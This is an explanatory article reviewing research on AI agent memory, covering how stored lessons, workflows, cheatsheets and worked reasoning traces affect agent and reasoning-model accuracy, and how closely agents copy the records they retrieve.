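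ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points compared with the same agent without past records. The agent also needed fewer steps, for example 7.4 instead of 8.8 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it attempted each task five times and wrote its lessons by comparing the attempts, success rose by another 2 to 3 points. Workflows, which had added 12 points or more in the tests by Wang and colleagues, added 3.6 points with one of these newer models and 0.9 with another, and lowered success by 0.9 points with the third. The newer models may be able to produce most of a workflow's content without being given it, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

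The ReasoningBank lessons come from earlier tasks in the same test set, some of which share a template with later ones, so these gains partly reflect practice on near-identical tasks. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the storage step simple, so it adds items but never merges them. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes the resulting store as one that grows quickly and takes up many tokens, whereas a workflow store grows only as the agent finds new routines.

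### Tips with a stated trigger

Researchers at IBM went further in specifying when a lesson applies. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a model first traces an outcome back to the decision that caused it, which may lie many steps earlier. It then writes one of three kinds of tip. A strategy tip records what worked in a clean success, a recovery tip records how the agent got past an error, and an optimization tip records a faster way to do what the agent did slowly. In the paper's example, an agent empties an online shopping cart one item at a time, and the model writes a tip to use the single command that empties it at once.

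Each tip has a category, a series of steps and a trigger, such as "when checkout or payment operations fail". Some also include an action to avoid. The system can write tips for whole tasks or for subtasks such as logging in, which recur across apps. It groups similar subtasks and merges duplicate tips. When tips conflict, those from successful attempts take precedence.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld by giving a GPT-4.1 agent tips from training and development tasks, then running it on tasks it had not seen. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, typically with three variants each. With the tips, the agent completed 73.2% of individual tasks, up from 69.6%. It succeeded on every variant in 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0%, and the paper emphasizes this 14.3-point gain. On the hardest scenarios, that share rose from 19.1% to 47.6%. These percentages fit a test set of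 56 scenarios, so the overall gain is eight scenarios, six of them hard. The tips seem to have improved the agent's consistency across variants more than they enabled it to do new things.

The 14.3-point scenario gain came with subtask tips that a model selected for each new task. When the program selected them by embedding similarity instead, the agent completed slightly more tasks (73.8%), but the scenario gain was only 7.1 points. In one setting, tips made the agent worse. With whole-task tips from only the three closest matches and a loose similarity threshold, it completed 66.7% of tasks and 48.2% of scenarios, less than without any tips. On the easy training tasks, the agent's score fell from 100% without tips to 94.4% with them.

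### Advice that the model rewrites after every task

In all these systems, the store is a set of separate entries. Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), keeps a single document of strategies, formulas and pieces of code, which the model revises as it works through a series of problems. With *x*ᵢ for the problem, *M*ᵢ for the document and *ỹ*ᵢ for the answer, the basic version is

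$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator answers the problem with the document in its prompt. The curator then updates the document, adding what looks useful and correcting or deleting what looks wrong. The same model can fill both roles with different instructions, and neither role has access to the correct answers. Another version retrieves the three most similar earlier problems, with the model's answers to them, and updates the document before answering the new problem.

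The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o's success rose from 10% to 99% because, early in the series, it wrote a Python program that tries all combinations, stored it and ran it on every later puzzle. With the same instructions and an empty document, it reached only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not discover this approach. It kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%.

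On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 23% (about seven) with a minimal prompt and 50% (fifteen) with the cheatsheet. The minimal prompt lacked the cheatsheet version's instructions on writing and running code, so memory may not account for the whole difference. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini benefited little. Suzgun and colleagues explain that these models solved too few problems correctly, so the cheatsheet filled with flawed strategies.

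*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, has a model attempt a task, reflect on the attempt, and then curate a growing collection of advice that goes into the prompt for later tasks. Stein, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies*, describe it as an improvement on Dynamic Cheatsheet that gives more structure to the updates. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets agents revise this procedure as well as the advice. It reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. The resulting collections ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so the best length seems to vary widely.

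A long collection costs money on every call. Stein and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet inside an agent that writes and runs code, and added feedback on whether each answer was correct. The cost per problem reached $9.95 on one set of logic puzzles, compared with $0.15 for their own system, which stores something different.

### Named behaviours from mathematical reasoning

The shortest of these forms is a behaviour, a name with a one-line instruction, drawn from a reasoning trace. Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, noticed that reasoning models repeatedly derive the same intermediate results, such as the formula for a geometric series. They had a model solve a problem, reflect on its solution, and then write a list of behaviours. For example, *systematic_counting* is an instruction to go through each digit's contribution without overlap, to avoid missed cases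 and double counting.

For AIME, the researchers extracted 1,457 behaviours from 16 attempts at each of 60 problems from 2022 and 2023. For each new problem, the program retrieved the 40 behaviours with the closest embeddings. The researchers mainly found that the behaviours shortened the models' output. Across the AIME and MATH problem sets, two open reasoning models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens with the behaviours in the prompt, while their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The model must also read the 40 behaviours, but reading tokens is faster and usually cheaper than writing them.

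For MATH, Didolkar and colleagues used every trace, whether its answer was right or wrong, and wrong behaviours can get into such a store. One of their published examples, extracted from AIME problems, gives a formula for the radius of a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and the inside of its circumscribed circle. For an equilateral triangle with a circumradius of 1, the formula gives 1/6, but the correct radius is 2/3.

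Mathematics also makes it easier to preserve the conditions under which advice holds, because they are often part of a theorem. The behaviour for Fermat's little theorem includes the conditions that *p* is prime and does not divide *n*. Other entries, such as the instruction to always rationalize denominators, include no conditions.

### Storing a whole strategy as a program

Stein and colleagues store the procedure itself as a program, whereas the forms described so far are mostly text for a model to read while it decides what to do. The program specifies which model calls to make, with which instructions and settings, whether to run code, and when to stop. A memory holds successful programs, each with a description of the task it suited, and general notes on what works for which tasks. For each problem, a model reads the memory and writes a candidate program, and the system repeats this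 to get, say, five candidates. It runs them all, checks the answers and records the costs. Another model then updates the memory.

One example task was to count the animals and musical instruments that a narrator owns, in a text full of distractions. Before training, the system wrote an agent that ran Python code for up to 20 rounds, which got the answer wrong and cost $0.166. After training, it wrote a program that used a single detailed instruction to the model, including advice such as counting only the narrator's own things and using the final quantity when the text changes it several times. That program got the right answer for $0.062. The general notes can also record when a strategy fits. For example, one note is to reason step by step without code when a task needs subjective judgment rather than calculation.

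With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trained system solved 99% of unseen logic puzzles, compared with 79% for a fixed agent that writes code, and cost less than half as much. On counting tasks, it solved 99%, compared with 85% for the fixed agent. The paper's headline 111-fold cost reduction is relative to Dynamic Cheatsheet on the counting tasks, where the system cost about a third less than the fixed agent. Training requires knowing whether each answer was correct. The system also worked less well with weaker models. During training, accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 86% to 69% with one of the study's two open models and from 73% to 45% with the other.

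These programs still consist largely of model calls. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that a model still decides every step in ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and similar systems. Its method turns successful traces into a graph of steps that a program executes directly, calling a model only where the graph requires one.

### What each form keeps of the same attempt

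Suppose an agent has to cancel an order for a blue kettle in an online shop and report the refund.

1. It opens the list of orders. The kettle isn't among the ten orders on the page.
2. It opens the next page and finds the kettle, with the status "Processing".
3. It opens the order and clicks "Cancel order".
4. The site returns an error, because the agent has not given a reason.
5. The agent selects "No longer needed" and clicks again. The site confirms a refund of $32.
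6. The agent reports $32.

Suppose also that the shop allows cancellation only until an order ships, after which the customer has to request a return. The status in step 2 shows that the kettle has not shipped, but the agent never comments on it. The table illustrates what each form would probably keep, though the actual text would depend on the model that writes it.

| Form | Likely content | Likely losses |
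|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | All six steps, including the status | None |
| Workflow | "Cancel an order": open the order list, find {item}, click "Cancel order", choose {reason}, confirm | The kettle, the refund, the failed click, and probably the status |
| ExpeL rule | If an item is missing from a list, check the other pages | The site, the buttons and the status |
| ReasoningBank item | "Read error messages for missing input", with a sentence or two of explanation | The order of the steps and the status |
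| Cheatsheet or ACE entry | In this shop, a cancellation needs a reason | Most of the steps and the status |
| Named behaviour | *check_all_pages*: look through every page of a list before deciding that an item is absent | Everything about cancelling |
| Stored program | A browsing agent with instructions to check every page and report the refund, filed under "cancel an order" | The particular clicks and the status |
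| Tip with a trigger | When a cancellation fails for lack of a reason, choose one and retry; do not simply click again | The successful route to the order and the status |

The next task is to cancel an order for a lamp that has already shipped. The workflow now does the most harm because it closely resembles the task and gives exact steps, but the "Cancel order" button is no longer there. The ExpeL rule and the named behaviour are harmless but don't help with the return. The whole trajectory contains the word "Processing", so a careful model could notice the difference, though nothing in the record marks the word as important.

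The trigger in the last row is meant to state when a tip applies, but it doesn't solve the problem. A model can only write a trigger from what it sees in the attempt or already knows about online shops. The missing reason stands out because it caused an error. The order's status caused no trouble, so it looks like the kind of incidental detail that placeholders and summaries are meant to remove.

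A failure on the lamp task could reveal that shipped orders must be returned rather than cancelled. ReasoningBank could then store a warning to check the order's status first. ExpeL could derive the same rule if the agent failed to cancel the lamp and then succeeded on a retry by requesting a return. Dynamic Cheatsheet could amend its entry if the curator recognized the failure. Agent Workflow Memory discards failed attempts, so its workflow for cancelling orders would not change.

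## Why can worked examples lower the score of a reasoning model?

A stored lesson can mislead a model by leaving out a condition, but even a complete, correct solution to a similar problem can lower its score. The clearest evidence comes from reasoning models on single-answer problems.

Developers of these models warned about this early on. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that putting examples in the prompt consistently lowered the model's performance, though the warning gives no figures. It advised users to describe the problem and the output format and to leave examples out. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* is milder, and suggests trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage and found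 it interesting because he considers examples the most powerful prompting technique he knows.

### Close matches with good traces

The examples may have been poor. Many standard demonstrations date from when models were weaker, and a reasoning model's own traces are often better. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by supplying better examples. These came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of about 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, the team used embeddings to find the most similar questions in the collection and put them in the prompt with their traces and answers.

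The researchers tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. Three of the models were small ones from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. DeepSeek had trained the other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on R1's output. Every model did worse with examples, and more examples made the loss larger. On AIME, one example cut accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one example cut it by 1 to 5%, and three cut it by 4 to 8%.

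The result is surprising for the two DeepSeek models because they were trained on traces in the same style. Some theorists argue that in-context learning approximates gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. If so, putting R1's traces in the prompt should have had a similar effect to a little more of the same training.

Length may account for part of the loss, because a model that runs out of context fails even if it understood the examples. The retrieved AIME examples had traces of 6,142 tokens on average, followed by answers of about 750, and the researchers capped the context at 32,000 tokens. Three average examples would fill about 20,700 tokens, leaving roughly 11,000 for the model's own work, compared with 25,000 after one example. The GPQA traces were half as long, and the losses were smaller.

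### Harm to the reasoning and harm to the answer

Wang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's work into two stages. Given a question *x*, the model writes a trace *z* and then an answer *y*. With a set of examples *D* in the prompt, the probability of a particular trace and answer is

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

Here *p*(*z* | *x*, *D*) is the probability that the model writes this trace after reading the question and the examples, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*) is the probability that it then gives this answer, with the examples still in the prompt. The equation holds for any model, so it doesn't explain the lower score by itself. But *D* appears in both factors, so the examples can do harm in two ways. They can lead the model to reason badly, or to give a wrong answer after good reasoning, for instance by copying the example's conclusion.

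To separate the two factors, the researchers let the model write its trace with one example in the prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and the trace alone. This changes the second factor to *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) and leaves the first unchanged. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than when the model never saw an example.

A worked example can lower accuracy by making a model's reasoning worse and by making the model less likely to answer correctly after sound reasoning. As a hypothetical case, suppose that without examples a model writes a sound trace 60% of the time and then answers correctly 95% of the time, and that an unsound trace never leads to the right answer. Its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. If an example lowers the two rates to 45% and 80%, accuracy falls to 36%. Removing the example after the model has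 reasoned but before it answers restores the second rate to 95% and raises accuracy to 43%. The remaining 14-point loss comes from worse reasoning, and only a change to the reasoning stage can recover it.

### Copying steps because the wording matches

Wang and colleagues identify two ways in which examples harm the reasoning. One is "semantic misleading", in which the model treats a similar-looking question as the same question and copies steps from the old solution. In their main illustration, the target AIME problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example uses the same digits, but its goal is to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The model copied this step and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the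 digits in even positions must each sum to 18.

For a number to be divisible by 22, its last digit must be even, and the difference between the two position sums must be a multiple of 11. Wang and colleagues fault the model for ignoring both conditions. The copied number happens to be right. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the sums must be even, and a difference of 22 would require four different digits that sum to 7, which is impossible. The difference must therefore be 0, so both sums are 18. But the model had not worked this out, and nothing in the example showed a need to check the last digit. Using the sums but ignoring the last digit gives 4,608 numbers, twice the correct 2,304.

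A chemistry question shows the same failure. The example and the target both asked for a ranking of compounds, and the example ranked them by how crowded the reacting carbon atom was. The target concerned substituted benzene rings, where the position of a new group depends on the group already attached. The model copied the example's approach of sorting by one simple rule and overlooked exceptions such as the halogens.

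In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether worked examples help more when they resemble the test question. For each question, they filled the prompt with either the most similar or the least similar examples available, as measured by question embeddings. The similar examples did better on BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On geometry, number theory and a set of questions about detective stories, they did worse than both the dissimilar examples and an unselected set. The pattern held for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

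Similar bank messages usually have the same label, but similar geometry problems may need different methods. In one of their geometry problems, the target is a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at a right angle and splits it in two, and the task is to find the length of one of the pieces. The closest match by embedding is also a diagram of right-angled triangles with a missing length, but its triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so its solution halves a side twice. Halving does not work on the target, where the answer, 64, comes from similar triangles or Pythagoras's theorem.

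### Missing the strategy that would have helped

The other failure that Wang and colleagues describe is "strategy transfer failure", in which the example contains a useful method but the model doesn't apply it. They illustrate it with an AIME problem about choosing 8 chairs from a row of 16 so that nobody sits next to two other people. In the retrieved example, certain pairs can't be adjacent, and the solution begins by listing them: A and B, B and C, and so on. The same method of turning an abstract rule into an explicit list of forbidden patterns would show that no three consecutive chairs can be chosen.

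The model skipped the listing and misread the rule as forbidding any two people from sitting next to each other. It kept the example's restriction on pairs but not its method. The real rule allows 2,907 ways to choose the chairs, while the mistaken one allows only 9.

Sometimes the model transfers only part of a method. In one physics case, the worked example calculated a particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it because a fast particle ages more slowly, and multiplied it by the particle's speed to get the distance it travels. The target problem needed the same three steps, but the model left out the lengthening, so its distance was too short. Wang and colleagues illustrate both failures with individual cases and do not measure how often each occurs, so it is unclear how much of the loss each explains.

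### Insight-to-Solve

Insight-to-Solve, a proposed remedy, uses one worked example per question but hides the example's reasoning trace from the model while it reasons about the new problem.

1. **Compare.** The model reads the two questions, without the old solution, and describes how they are alike and how they differ. It might note that both involve remainders, but that the new one also requires an even number.
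2. **Extract.** The model reads the comparison and the old trace and writes down only the strategies that are likely to carry over. The instructions forbid it to solve the new problem at this stage.
3. **Reason.** The model writes a trace for the new problem, guided by the extracted strategies. The old trace is no longer in the prompt.
4. **Answer.** The model gives its answer from the question and the new trace.

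On the chairs problem, a good comparison would record that the old rule is about pairs and the new one is about a person with two neighbours. An extended version, Insight-to-Solve+, adds up to three rounds in which the model looks for an error in its new trace, reviews the suggested corrections and revises the trace.

Both versions scored higher than the same models without examples on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Because each version calls the model several times, Wang and colleagues also compared them with majority voting, where the model solves the problem several times without examples and the most common answer is used. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

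| Model and test | No example | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Insight-to-Solve+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
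| R1-Distill-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |

Insight-to-Solve beat a vote among three solutions by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME 2025, which is less than one problem, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On GPQA it won by 0.2 points or less. The extended version did slightly worse than a vote among 32 solutions on AIME. Voting therefore achieves much of the gain over a single attempt without any example. Insight-to-Solve may still need less compute than a vote among three, since it generates only one full solution.

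The most striking result is the rise in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score on AIME from 34% to 48%, about four more problems out of 30. Averaging over five runs reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but the result still depends on those 30 problems. GPT-4.1 is also not a reasoning model, and OpenAI's guide contrasts it with those that are. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME, less than one problem, and 1.7 points on GPQA, about three questions out of 198.

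The method also helped unevenly on open-ended questions, which GPT-4.1 graded against reference answers it had written itself. On general-knowledge reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.7% to 66.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 51.3% to 51.7%, and it fell to 49.3% with the extra rounds of revision.

### Strong models often gain little from examples

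For strong models without special training in long reasoning, examples tend to make little difference. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. It found a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K. Common evaluation programs take the last number in the output as the model's answer, but models without examples often wrote their answer in a marked box, as instructed, and then kept writing. Examples led the models to use the expected format, and the resulting higher scores looked like better reasoning.

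After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues gave the models eight examples, chosen by one of seven methods. Recent models did about as well as they did without examples, or worse. Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 made better examples than traditional solutions but rarely beat using no examples. Replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" usually changed little, especially for the largest model, so the models can't have relied much on the content. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did improve with examples.

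Worked examples can change which problems a model solves even when its average score stays about the same. LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with them, but only 91 of the errors were on the same problems. It missed 92 problems only without examples and 91 only with them, so the examples evidently helped on some problems and hurt on about as many others.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. They tested DeepSeek's smaller R1 models on AIME 2024 and found that a single worked example was best. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 10% to 56.7%, while five examples raised it to 43.3%. They explain that these models overthink without examples. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflective phrases per problem, such as "Wait, let me check", when given no examples,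 and fewer than three when given five.

However, the scores without examples are suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model solved 42% of AIME 2025 without examples in the study by Wang and colleagues, but 6.7% of AIME 2024 in the study by Ge and colleagues. Ge and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, which can trap a model in repetition, and hundreds of reflections on one problem suggest that this happened. The examples may have compensated for this poor setup. The 8-billion-parameter model, the only one that did reasonably well without examples, fell from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME 2024 when given five examples.

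Examples can also give a model information that it can't work out by reasoning. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full R1 model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive. Its accuracy was 76.8% without examples and 91.3% with 30. The boundaries between levels are a convention of the data set, and examples convey them well. This result contradicts the claim by Guo and colleagues that examples always lower R1's performance.

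Reasoning ability does not ensure that a model learns well from examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) studies tasks where a model must infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. Models with long reasoning used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, and did no better. One proposed explanation is that the written reasoning puts more text between the examples and the answer.

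### Many solutions written by the model itself

Before the first reasoning models appeared, a model's own solutions seemed to be a very good source of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues put large numbers of demonstrations in long prompts. In one variant, the model generated several solutions to each practice problem, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct answer. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), these examples beat ordinary ones over a wide range of prompt sizes. The method is similar to the way Sarukkai and colleagues built up a store of examples from an agent's successes, but it applies to single-answer problems.

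This contradicts the results of Wang and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Agarwal and colleagues compared one kind of example with another, whereas Wang and colleagues compared using examples with using none. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different kind of model and far more examples, which were shorter.

Chung and colleagues gave reasoning models between 16 and 128 worked solutions and found that more solutions generally helped. On geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its own reasoning became 24% shorter. Models without long reasoning often got worse with more examples. But the comparison starts at 16 examples, so we can't tell from it whether 128 are better than none.

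The source of the solutions also affected scores. On number theory with 128 examples, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with solutions it had written itself and 91.2% with those from the data set. Familiarity seemed to matter more than correctness. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 of its own solutions that ended in wrong answers and 23.6% with 16 correct solutions from the data set. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model follows reasoning more easily when it resembles what the model would have written.

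A stronger model's solutions are sometimes better examples, however. With 16 number theory examples, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% using solutions by the larger Qwen3-14B and 83.6% using its own. With 128 examples, it scored 88.5% using its own solutions and 81.2% using the larger model's. The advantage of a model's own solutions may help explain why R1's traces lowered smaller models' scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, but the link is uncertain because that study used at most three examples and Chung and colleagues never used fewer than 16.

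To test whether the models use the steps in the examples, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the reasoning with the reasoning from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B. The steps helped somewhat, but the models kept most of their accuracy when nearly every explanation belonged to a different problem.

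### Tests on larger models in 2026

Complete traces harm larger models less, but they still do some harm. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They stored traces that an earlier Gemini reasoning model had produced on about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. For each question, they retrieved the three closest records and told the model to use any helpful hints and strategies in them.

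The experiment compared complete traces with 512-token pieces and with versions that a small model had rewritten as at most seven steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, on GPQA Diamond, and on 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Test | Model | No example | Complete traces | Pieces | Rewritten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
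| AIME | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

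Complete traces lowered the score in four of the nine cases, including all three on GPQA. The largest loss was GPT-OSS-120B's 5 points on AIME, or three problems out of 60. Pieces of traces raised the score in every case, though often by only a few questions. Arabzadeh and colleagues think complete traces are too long and contain too much irrelevant material. A 512-token piece also seldom contains an entire solution, which may make the model less likely to mistake the old problem for the new one.

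Gemini gained 20 points on AIME when given complete traces, but part of that gain probably comes from finishing within the limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. On one AIME problem, all eight of its attempts without examples broke off in mid-sentence. When given three short notes about common mistakes in loosely related proofs, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts.

Which model wrote the traces can matter more than their form. Three models solved the same 59,000 problems, and each set of traces was used in turn as examples. With traces by GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5's score on GPQA fell from 83.8% to 52.0%, while the other two models' scores changed by less than a point. Because only one model's score collapsed, the drop may reflect a fault in that run. But traces by the older Gemini model worked best in most comparisons, so a good solver does not necessarily write good examples.

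*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a similar effect of model size on logic puzzles. The paper added distracting material to the questions in eight examples and shuffled their premises, but left the reasoning and answers correct. On the hard puzzles, Qwen2.5-14B scored 9.3% lower and Qwen2.5-72B 4.9% lower than with clean examples, while more recent large models stayed within about 2% of their clean-example scores.

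The order of the examples can affect even a strong model's score. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same 16 geometry examples in two orders. It solved 80.4% of the problems when each example led smoothly to the next, as judged by their embeddings, and 72.7% when the order forced abrupt changes of topic. With 128 examples, the two scores were less than a percentage point apart. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 date from 2025, and neither study includes the much stronger models of late 2026.

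## How closely does an agent copy the record it retrieves?

The reasoning models that copied steps from a similar problem got their examples from a fixed collection, but an agent that stores its own work produces the examples it may later retrieve. Xiong and colleagues ran three such agents on more than a thousand tasks each and found a pattern they call *experience-following*. When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the recorded output.

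### How to measure copying

The agents do very different work, so each one needs its own measures of similarity.

| Agent | What it does | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Writes code that answers a question about hospital patients | Cosine between embeddings of the two questions | Score from a program that detects copied Python code |
| Driving | Plans a car's path for the next few seconds | Distance between vectors for the car's state, goal and recent path | Distance between two planned paths |
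| Network intrusion | Names the type of attack, if any, from measurements of network traffic | Average difference across the measurements | Similarity between embeddings of the two answers |

The health-record agent allows the most direct test, because plagiarism detectors for code already exist. The detector compares the agent's new code with the code in the retrieved record whose question is closest. For driving, a formula turns the distance between two paths *v*₁ and *v*₂ into a similarity:

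$$\text{similarity} = \exp\left(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

Identical paths score 1, paths with a squared distance of 0.5 score 0.61, and paths with a squared distance of 2 score 0.14. In the paper's appendix, the second path in the comparison is the correct path, but a measure of copying has to use the path in the retrieved record. For network traffic, the difference between two numbers is their gap divided by the larger number, so rates of 80 and 100 packets per second differ by 0.2. Yes-or-no measurements differ by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

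Output similarity rose with input similarity for all three agents. For the driving agent, the pattern held with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. However, the plots show running averages across tasks, so neighbouring points share nearly all their data, and the link is probably looser on individual tasks than the smooth curves suggest.

### Does the record cause the resemblance?

Similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, so two outputs can match without any copying. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent depends on its records by tampering with them. In ExpeL, one of the systems they tested, an agent sees both distilled rules and whole successful trajectories. They emptied the trajectories, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks.

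On most tasks, giving GPT-4o empty or unrelated trajectories lowered its success about as much as leaving the trajectories out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a large Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. Tampering with the distilled rules had much less effect. The agents depended little on trajectories when they could answer from general knowledge. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with intact trajectories and 63 to 65% with damaged ones.

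Agents also pick up habits from a record, including good ones. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), which describes a system that stores and prunes an agent's experiences, gives an example from simulated share trading. Without past experience, the agent made up the current price of Apple shares and the purchase failed, but with it, the agent looked up the price first and completed the trade.

*Experience Rot* (2026) measured how often agents check their work when their experience comes from an earlier version of a system that has since changed. The check was to read back an entry, such as a calendar event, after saving it. The researchers wrote some of the earlier histories by hand, and agents produced the others by doing the earlier task themselves. When a hand-written history included the check, agents checked their own first entry 84% of the time and succeeded on 88% of tasks. When the same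 history ended with an announcement that the event was scheduled, they checked 17% of the time and succeeded on 58%. When agents had done the earlier task themselves, they checked 30% of the time and succeeded on 46%.

In this experiment, histories with the check caused about a fifth as much loss as the agents' own experience, so tests with tidy hand-written records can badly underestimate the harm.

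### What to let into the store

If agents follow the records they retrieve, the quality of those records should matter a great deal. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for maintaining the store of records. One kept the store fixed. The other three added the agent's new attempts during the run, either all of them, only those that a language model accepted, or only those that passed a strict check against the correct answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

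| Agent | Fixed store | Every attempt | Model as judge | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network intrusion | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt was the worst policy for all three agents. On health records and driving, the agents did better with the fixed store, which added nothing new. The strict check was best for all three and more than doubled the fixed store's result on health records. Results varied least across policies on network intrusion. The percentages there are consistent with a set of 1,200 tasks, so the strict check's lead over the fixed store would be about 36 tasks, and the differences among the other three policies would be a few tasks each.

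The model judge helped greatly on health records but did worse than the fixed store on driving. It was lenient on both. For health records, the judgement was only the model's own signal that it considered the task finished. For driving, the judge was told to check whether the path generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the permitted area and avoided collisions. The strict check required the path to be within 2.5 of the correct one on average.

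The final store sizes suggest that the health-record judge let through many wrong answers. Starting from 100 records, the agent ended with 1,012 under the strict check and 1,881 under the model judge. If the strict check and the accuracy score use the same test, the 912 new records and the 38.9% accuracy imply about 2,300 tasks. With the model judge, the agent answered roughly 730 of these correctly but stored almost 1,800 attempts, so more than half of the new records would be wrong. The agent still did far better with this store than with the fixed one. A closely matching record may help an agent that copies from it even if some details are wrong.

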